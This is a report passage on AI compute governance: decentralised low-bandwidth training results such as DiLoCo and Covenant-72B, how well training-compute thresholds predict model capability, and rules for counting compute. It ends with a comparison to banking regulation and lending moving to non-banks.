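The most systematic evidence comes from a Google study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with up to eight groups, synchronising every 30 steps. With eight groups, the loss (prediction error) was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two groups, the largest model's loss was slightly lower than under ordinary training.

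Charles and colleagues then used these trends to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. At 10 billion, the loss was 0.2% lower with two groups and 0.3% higher with four, while total communication fell more than 100-fold. With four groups, the gap in loss narrowed from 2.0% for the smallest model to 0.2% at 4 billion parameters, then widened slightly at 10 billion, perhaps because the team did not tune the settings at that size.

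These percentages understate the drop in efficiency, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. On the study's fitted curve, an ordinary run with about a fifth less compute would reach a loss 1.1% higher. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight DiLoCo groups is less compute-efficient than training with one by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six, which Epoch AI calls a naive estimate.

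Douillard and colleagues tested the decoupled version with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The largest model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, against 67.8% with ordinary training, and 55.3% on image benchmarks, against 56.2%. Individual scores varied more. After fine-tuning, a model of 5 billion parameters scored lower than its ordinarily trained counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). With benchmarks this noisy, a small loss of quality could easily go unnoticed.

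The savings in bandwidth are much larger than any of these differences. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the required connection fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same connections. Douillard and colleagues concede that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since a company planning ordinary training across sites would arrange more bandwidth.

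The team also showed that one run can combine two generations of Google's chips. The slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random delays, yet the trained model was about as good as when every group waited for the others. Counting only identical chips could therefore miss some of the hardware available for a run. The team's most striking figures, for clusters of over a million chips, come from simulated hardware failures, while the real experiments used thousands of chips.

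### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model that a team has trained over the internet. The model has about 73 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. A program checked each contribution by measuring whether it reduced the model's error. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and at least 70 groups took part over the whole run.

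Each group trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared its changes. It sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the size of each. It stored the rest and added them to the next round. This method, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Storing the remainder probably makes such coarse numbers workable, since Douillard and colleagues found that cutting their own messages to 2 bits raised the loss by 32%. Compression made each message 146 times smaller. Because the groups also communicated only once every 30 steps, they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged full 32-bit gradients at every step.

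Lidin and colleagues report that the groups waited 70 seconds per round and spent 94.5% of their time computing, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of at most 110. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at the stated compression each group had to upload about 2 gigabytes per round, which takes over two minutes at 110 megabits per second. The real connections were probably several times faster than stated, though still very slow compared with those in a data centre.

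On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data since then could have made up for losses from the slow connections. An earlier internet run, Psyche Consilience, had 40 billion parameters and slightly more text but scored only 24.2% on MMLU, about as well as guessing. Its developers used a different method, but the result suggests that low-bandwidth runs of this size can also go badly.

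| | Largest model compared | Groups | Communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters | 2 or 4 | over 100 times less in total | loss 0.2% lower or 0.3% higher |
| Douillard and colleagues | 9 billion | 8 | about 240 times less bandwidth (simulated) | about equal on benchmarks |
| Lidin and colleagues | 73 billion | up to 20 | over 4,000 times less per step | mixed, with no controlled comparison |

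### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably even further ahead of Covenant-72B. Their developers have not published figures.

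The computation used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than that of frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that their organisers can gather enough hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. But Bitcoin pays its participants well, and a shared AI model has no comparable source of income yet. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

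Training over slow connections would reach a fixed legal threshold sooner than it would catch up with the largest training runs, which keep growing. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is about 21 times the total used to train Covenant-72B, a gap that would close in roughly one year if growth continued at the recent rate.

### Linking a few large data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes this community training from runs that large companies spread over several of their own data centres. The companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that American grid operators take over 55 months to process connection requests of 200 megawatts or more. Smaller sites near power plants with spare capacity are easier to supply.

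Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical training run on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The run would use ordinary data parallelism and synchronise after every batch. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process and a quarter of a second to synchronise, so training would take at most 5% longer. Neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 million gigabits per second, over a million times the bandwidth in Google's 12-billion-parameter test. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

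Companies already distribute training on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for it, because long links add points of failure and require permits from many jurisdictions.

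Such a network would be hard to overlook. Each site in the example draws at least 300 megawatts, and known companies would own the sites and the fibre. A regulator would mainly need to define a cluster so that linked sites count as one.

### Are fast links and large clusters still good markers?

Low-communication methods help only with the links between groups of chips. Covenant-72B was too large to train on one chip, so each group divided it among eight B200s, which had to exchange data at every step. A limit on each chip's own links, like the 600 gigabytes per second in the 2022 US rule, would still slow that work. In a partial exception described by Epoch AI, the start-up Pluralis split a model itself across the internet by compressing the data that passes between layers by a factor of up to 100, though only at 8 billion parameters.

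The speed of the network joining the groups has become a much weaker marker. In both Covenant-72B and Google's test, it was far below the threshold of 100 gigabits per second in the 2023 US reporting rule. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 scattered machines generated attempted solutions to problems for a 32-billion-parameter model to learn from. The machines could use a version of the model several updates old, so they didn't have to wait for each new one.

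A very large cluster still shows that its owner could train a frontier model, but the lack of such a cluster is no longer good evidence that a developer can't train a fairly large model. Hyperdimensional's 2024 newsletter essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, warned early that developers could split a run to keep each facility below a limit. Splitting a run doesn't reduce its total operations, so a threshold for training compute still applies in law, but a regulator who relies on data centres to report large customers may not learn of the run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this and finds that small unregistered sites could together exceed existing thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

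Such projections go well beyond the experiments. The controlled comparisons stop at 10 billion parameters and eight groups, apart from a few small tests with 16 groups, in which Douillard and colleagues found that quality fell slightly. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 400 groups the size of Covenant-72B's to finish in the same time, or fewer, larger groups. The penalty per group seems to shrink as models get larger and grows as groups are added, but nobody has published a test of both effects at the scale of a frontier model.

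Communication may eventually limit training even inside the best data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this would begin at about 2 × 10^28 operations, 40 times the total used to train Grok 4, unless developers can use much larger batches. A developer at that scale would have good reason to keep buying the fastest links available, even if smaller projects can train over slower ones.

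## Training compute as a predictor of model capability

A threshold on total training compute covers training runs spread across several sites as well as those in one data centre. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in capability. Over several years, rising compute accounts for most of the improvement in the best models. It explains much less of the difference between models of similar size. The same number of operations also produces a more capable model each year.

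### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

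In the EU, a company whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can examine models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's law requires developers above its threshold to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and adds duties for companies with high revenue.

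The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing the rules for high-risk systems among other changes. In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold for general-purpose models as 10^25.

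### From prediction error to capability

The case for counting operations began with scaling laws. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found that a language model's error falls smoothly as training compute grows:

log(error) = a + b × log(compute)

Here b is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by about the same percentage. Developers could train several small models, fit the line and predict how a much larger one would perform.

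The relationship holds only if the developer uses the compute well. Since training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the same total can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan's team recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this correction alone was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023's large models.

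Lower error also doesn't translate evenly into new abilities. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes a jump in arithmetic scores at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to an answer that is nearly right. That may be correct, but many tasks a regulator worries about are also all-or-nothing, such as breaking into a bank's computers, where a program that almost succeeds does no harm.

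### How closely benchmark scores follow compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the same increase would raise a 50% score only to 61%.

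Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. Compute, date and developer together still left 47% of the variation in the full sample unexplained. Among the major developers' models, after adjusting for release period and developer, one at the 90th percentile performed as if it had 41 times the compute of one at the 10th.

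A spread that wide matters for a threshold. If the spread is even on both sides of the average, a very successful run of 1.6 × 10^24 operations produces a model as good as one from an average run of 10^25. A disappointing run might need 6.4 × 10^25 for the same result. Part of the spread comes from fine-tuning, which adds little to total compute, because many models in the data are differently fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

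Mertens and colleagues find a much larger role for compute at the frontier. They compared the best model at the start of their period, Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, GPT-4.5. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between them, and its estimated share of the top model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. These shares describe two models and don't show how well compute ranks the leading models of any one year. The calculation also assumes that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI considers the largest known run. Compute remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues left out models with such speculative estimates, so that finding is probably more reliable than the percentages.

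A single exam soon becomes too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. The calculation doesn't use training compute, so the researchers could compare the resulting capabilities with compute afterwards. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Within families of Llama models that share a training method, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

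There are exceptions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering, scores 2.16 on this scale, slightly above the far larger GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Newer models have tended to use more compute, so a simple correlation with compute also reflects improvements in method.

A regulator may care more about the best model somebody could build from a given training run than about the typical one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that only 2% of fine-tuned models exceed. At 10^24 operations, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

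The boundary was then fitted on older models and checked against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so the same pre-training run supported better models later. Before fine-tuning, larger models sometimes scored worse than smaller ones, but the best fine-tuned versions improved much more consistently with compute.

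Compute therefore seems to be a better measure of a model's potential than of its performance at release. But the test is easy, since even a boundary that ignored compute and used one score for every model missed the 98% target by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the boundary based on compute.

Evidence on how well training compute predicts capability is most limited for the models that thresholds are meant to cover. Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimate of their training compute.

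### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the fall might come from better training data, which would make the name a little misleading. It puts the improvement at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, with great uncertainty.

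The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year for improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is six, but their estimates from three families of Llama models range from one to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates under which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, or improves about three to four times a year.

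The lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, which excludes much of what developers improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute.

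If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C operations takes C ÷ g^t after t years. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, so setting t = 3 gives roughly the compute now needed for a capability that took 10^25 operations then.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years for what first took 10^25 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
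|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a long-run rate. A single A100 chip at peak speed could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days. An improvement of 60 times a year might describe the months just after a capability first appears, when other developers are catching up quickly. A rate of three to six times a year seems more plausible over several years and would mean that the EU threshold has drifted by a factor of 27 to 216.

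Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets most. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes made little difference, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the results for larger models are extrapolated.

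Mertens and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Both results can be right, because Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested network designs and training procedures, while the models in the Mertens study also had better data and fine-tuning. Some of those models also learned from the output of stronger models, which takes little compute and improves small models.

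The compute used in the largest training runs, however, grows about fivefold a year, which is a reason to raise the threshold. A government that wants to cover only the largest models would have to raise it fivefold every year, while one that wants to keep covering the capabilities that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP had in 2023 would have to lower it, perhaps threefold a year. After three years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

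### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat compute as a filter, not as a measure of risk. They want regulators to use a threshold to identify models that might be dangerous and to make the developers pay to find out whether they are. A threshold could also trigger precautions, as long as the developer can drop them when tests show they are unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute rests largely on the weakness of the alternatives. Capability tests, risk estimates and user numbers come too late to help choose which models to examine, since the tests and estimates require a model to study and user numbers are unknown until release. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, is a better proxy in principle but much harder to measure. They would add some of these measures later, for example by testing models above the compute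 threshold or by also covering models with very many users.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that without a compute threshold to filter models, every new one would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which large companies can afford but start-ups can't. The essay proposes setting the threshold just above the models already known to be safe. The regulator can raise it if the next generation also turns out to be harmless.

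This largely avoids the problem of aging when the aim is to catch a dangerous capability the first time it appears. Results on frontier models support this approach, since new capabilities have mostly come from very large training runs. It does little about smaller models that reach the same capability a year or two later, which the essay deliberately leaves aside.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that governments chose their thresholds without showing that anything important happens at those levels. Better data and fine-tuning can improve a model with little extra compute, and small models often outperform much larger ones. She gives the example of Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's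 Llama 3 8B surpassed within a year.

The example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because compute was only a moderately poor guide to capability here, while parameter count was a very poor one. Llama 3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Training therefore took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, about five times as many.

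Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose, since a filter can tolerate some errors that a final judgement can't. This is a fair point about models wrongly included, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to run some tests. But the filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, and as methods improve, capable models need less compute and are more likely to fall there. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

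### Reasoning models and inference

Models trained to reason have posed the strongest challenge since 2024 to using training compute as a predictor of capability. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most rules for advanced AI assume progress will come from ever larger pre-training runs. Caputo expected that assumption to fail, partly because developers were running short of text. One estimate puts the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion. If other methods take over, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few familiar ones.

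Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model. But the largest training runs have also kept growing, so reasoning has added to the effect of scale without replacing it. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models from their main analysis because they couldn't count the compute used to answer questions. When they included those models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, but training compute was still the largest factor.

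Reinforcement learning is the easier part of the problem, because it is still part of training and a rule can count its operations. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, reasoning that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much and that the established scaling laws describe only pre-training. Both reasons have weakened now that reinforcement learning can involve generating enormous numbers of long attempts. The AI Act instead counts the compute used for everything meant to improve a model before release.

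Compute spent on answering questions is harder to include, because it depends on how long each user lets the model think, and nobody knows the amount when training ends. The essay in Transformer suggests counting inference as well, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The second option, which appeared in versions of California's failed bill SB 1047, would close the gap in principle, but it requires testing models below the threshold, which the threshold was meant to avoid. The EU has a similar fallback, since the Commission can designate models that fall below its threshold. Caputo doubts that this power will cover many more models in practice, because the regulator has limited staff and the law offers no other clear way to choose which models to examine.

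### What counts as training

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The student can become far more capable than its own training compute suggests, because much of the compute went into training the teacher. This creates a potential loophole if a rule counts only the student's compute.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for V3, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger reasoning model that V3 had learned from. Accounting for the compute is also difficult because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and would have to decide how to divide the compute between them.

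A made-up example shows how much the counting method matters. A developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher model with 200 billion parameters. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens of training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The developer also uses 3 × 10^24 operations on experiments and failed runs, 6 × 10^24 on pre-training the student model, and 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

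| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's pre-training | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Also synthetic text and fine-tuning | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Also experiments and failed runs | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also the teacher's training | 3.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

A recital that guides interpretation of the AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which matches the second row. It doesn't mention failed runs or training a teacher, although its wording might be broad enough to include them. The teacher would exceed the threshold on its own, but the act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. A developer that keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the student might therefore avoid the duties for both.

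Casper and colleagues would count everything in the table. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out discarded branches. Such a rule would let a developer move work into exempt activities. Casper and colleagues would also count paid queries to another company's model, using an estimate if the exact compute is unknown. They would require an itemised report that an auditor can check.

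Casper and colleagues would exclude two kinds of compute from a model's total. The first is compute used purely to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to skip that work. The second is compute that other developers used to produce free, openly available models and data, because it is often impossible to trace. If the teacher in the example were a model that anybody could download, the student's total would be 1.08 × 10^25, barely above the threshold. A developer could exploit this second exclusion by publishing its own half-finished model and then continuing to train it, so they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within about six months before the new project began.

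Another company can also change a model after release by fine-tuning it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the result as a new model, and the company as its provider, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the student, at 7.8 × 10^24 operations, that threshold is 2.6 × 10^24. SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

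Few modifications are likely to use close to a third of the original training compute. The largest case of fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from a small robotics model, took about 14% of the pre-training compute. Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A company could therefore make a model much more capable with a small fraction of the original compute, without becoming responsible for a new model. This spares the many small firms that adapt existing models for ordinary uses from that responsibility. If the original developer has published the parameters, it may also leave nobody with a duty to test the modified version.

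## Bank regulation by type of institution and the growth of less regulated lending

Banking has the longest and best-measured record of the boundary problem, in which business moves away from the companies a rule covers. Governments regulate banks more strictly than other lenders, and economists have studied many occasions when bank rules tightened. Usually some lending moved to less regulated companies, but seldom all of it, and banks often kept part of the risk. Regulation was only one cause of the shift.

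### What makes a lender a bank

In law, a bank is a company with a licence to take deposits from the public. It lends most of this money for years but promises depositors they can withdraw it at any time, which works as long as they don't all ask at once. To prevent these bank runs, governments insure deposits up to a limit and let banks borrow from the central bank in an emergency. In exchange, banks accept supervision and limits on what they can do.

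One of the most important limits is the capital requirement. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so the bank doesn't have to repay it. If a bank makes loans of $100 with $92 of borrowed money and $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum for the ratio

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

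in which safe assets, such as government bonds, count for less than risky loans. A bank can therefore raise its ratio by adding capital or by getting rid of risky loans.

Bankers usually want less capital than regulators do. Suppose loans of $100 earn $5 a year after costs, and borrowed money costs 4%. With $5 of capital, the bank earns a profit of $1.20, a 24% return for its shareholders. With $10 of capital, the profit is $1.40 but the return is only 14%. In theory, the extra capital makes the bank safer, so shareholders should accept the lower return and creditors should charge less interest. Goodhart (2010), in *The Emerging New Architecture of Financial Regulation*, explains why this theory works poorly for banks. Creditors who expect a government rescue don't reward a bank for being safer. Lenders in wholesale markets tend to cut off a risky bank instead of raising its interest rate,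 and outsiders can't easily tell whether a high return comes from skill or from risk.

Companies without a banking licence can do much of a bank's work. A money-market fund pools savers' money and buys short-term debt from governments, banks and other companies. Savers can withdraw their money on any day, so the fund resembles a deposit account, but it has no deposit insurance or bank capital requirement. Finance companies make loans. *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022), a Federal Reserve Board study, describes them as doing more or less what banks do, but without funding from insured depositors. A bank can also set up a separate company, called a vehicle, which buys loans with money raised by selling short-term debt to investors.

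Economists call such lenders non-banks or shadow banks. *Shadow Banking and Financial Instability*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes a narrower definition of shadow banking by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. This definition covers lending at least partly outside the banking system that involves leverage (using borrowed money to hold more assets) and maturity transformation (borrowing for short periods to lend for long ones).

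### Goodhart's boundary argument

Goodhart published his argument during the financial crisis of 2008, and an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* gives it in full:

1. An effective rule stops banks from doing something they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their return on capital.
2. Companies outside the rule can then offer savers a higher return, or borrowers a better loan, than banks can.
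3. Savers and borrowers move to those companies. Banks protect their business by opening affiliates on the unregulated side.
4. In a panic, investors pull their money out of the unprotected companies and put it into banks. The unprotected companies have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the crisis worse.

The argument applies only to rules that constrain banks. Some rules raise profits instead, by making customers trust the product or by keeping competitors out. Goodhart also suspects that a rule nobody tries to avoid may have no effect.

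His main illustration is an old proposal for "narrow banks", which would hold only safe assets they could sell immediately. The government would protect their depositors but let any other financial company fail if it got into trouble. Nineteenth-century Britain had something similar in the Post Office Savings Bank and the Trustee Savings Banks. But a bank that holds only safe assets can't pay much interest or offer overdrafts, so in normal times customers prefer the riskier banks, which grow faster and come to provide most of the credit. By the time they get into trouble, they have too many customers for the government to let them fail.

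Britain's "fringe banks", which operated outside the controls on ordinary banks, financed much of the country's property boom and collapsed in 1973 when property prices did. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and a 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

Removing the line between regulated and unregulated lenders isn't realistic. Goodhart thinks people would not accept the results of leaving all banks unregulated, and that controlling every lender would be incompatible with a market economy. Even without bank regulation, savers would still move between deposits and cash, because deposits, unlike cash, are at risk if a bank fails.

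### The border between countries

Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, add a second boundary, between countries with different laws. A borrower who can't get a loan from a bank at home may get one from a bank abroad, and the home regulator has little power over the foreign bank.

Whether it is a failure when lending moves outside a regulator's rules depends on what the regulator wants. British regulators were relieved that foreign banks rather than British ones financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, because their job was to keep British banks from failing. The same loans would have been a problem for a regulator trying to slow property lending.

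Banks in the same city can also follow different countries' rules. A foreign bank in London can operate through a subsidiary, which is a British company and follows British capital rules, or through a branch, which is legally part of the foreign parent and follows the rules of the parent's home country. Arseneau and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek as evidence of leakage under these rules. British regulators gave each bank its own capital requirement and changed it over time, so the researchers could compare lenders that were subject to the requirements with lenders that were not. When requirements rose, the affected banks lent less and foreign branches lent more, offsetting part of the reduction.

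### When it pays to switch

A company's decision to cross a line can be written as a simple condition. It moves if

C > S + V

where C is the yearly cost of complying that it would avoid, S is the cost of switching, spread over the years it expects to benefit, and V is the yearly value that it or its customers lose by switching.

Suppose a bank holds loans of $1 billion and the rule requires capital of 8%, or $80 million. If capital costs 10% a year and debt 4%, using capital instead of debt costs the bank an extra $4.8 million a year. Now suppose the bank can move the loans to a vehicle with a capital requirement one-tenth as high. That extra cost falls to $0.48 million, so C is $4.32 million. Setting up and running the vehicle costs $1 million a year. Investors in the vehicle want 0.1 percentage points more interest than the bank's creditors, which costs another $1 million. The bank therefore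 gains $2.32 million a year by moving the loans. If investors wanted 0.4 points instead of 0.1, moving the loans would cost $5 million a year, more than it saves, so the bank would keep them.

V is small when the unregulated product is a close substitute for the regulated one, and Goodhart expects most of the movement in these cases. V can also be negative, as when a new lender offers a more convenient product. Customers will then switch even if C is zero, and a study that ignores this will overstate how much of the switching regulation caused.

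Because companies differ in all three quantities, a rule normally moves some of them and not others. Leakage measures the overall result:

leakage = rise in uncovered lending ÷ fall in covered lending

If a rule makes banks lend $100 million less and other lenders respond by lending $40 million more, leakage is 40% and total lending still falls by $60 million. Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, so most of the effort in the studies below goes into estimating it.

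### Interest ceilings and money-market funds

From the 1930s to the 1970s, most countries restricted bank lending or the interest banks could pay. Goodhart describes this as a quiet period in which banks made steady, low profits and few failed. In the United States, Regulation Q capped the rate banks could pay on savings accounts.

A ceiling on deposit interest rates costs savers nothing while market rates are below it, but inflation pushed US market rates far above the ceiling in the 1970s. With a ceiling of 5% and a market rate of 10%, for example, a saver with $10,000 in the bank missed out on $500 a year in interest. Money-market funds offered the market rate, less a small fee, to people who could not afford to buy large amounts of government or company debt themselves. Many of these savers switched, giving up deposit insurance but still able to get their money at short notice.

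Congress phased out most of the ceilings in the 1980s, but the funds survived because they had built up their own customers and business by then. Removing the rule therefore did not reverse the movement it had encouraged. In 2008, one large fund could not repay its investors in full, and the government guaranteed others. Goodhart uses these funds as an example of how an unregulated product gains public protection when enough of its customers are voters.

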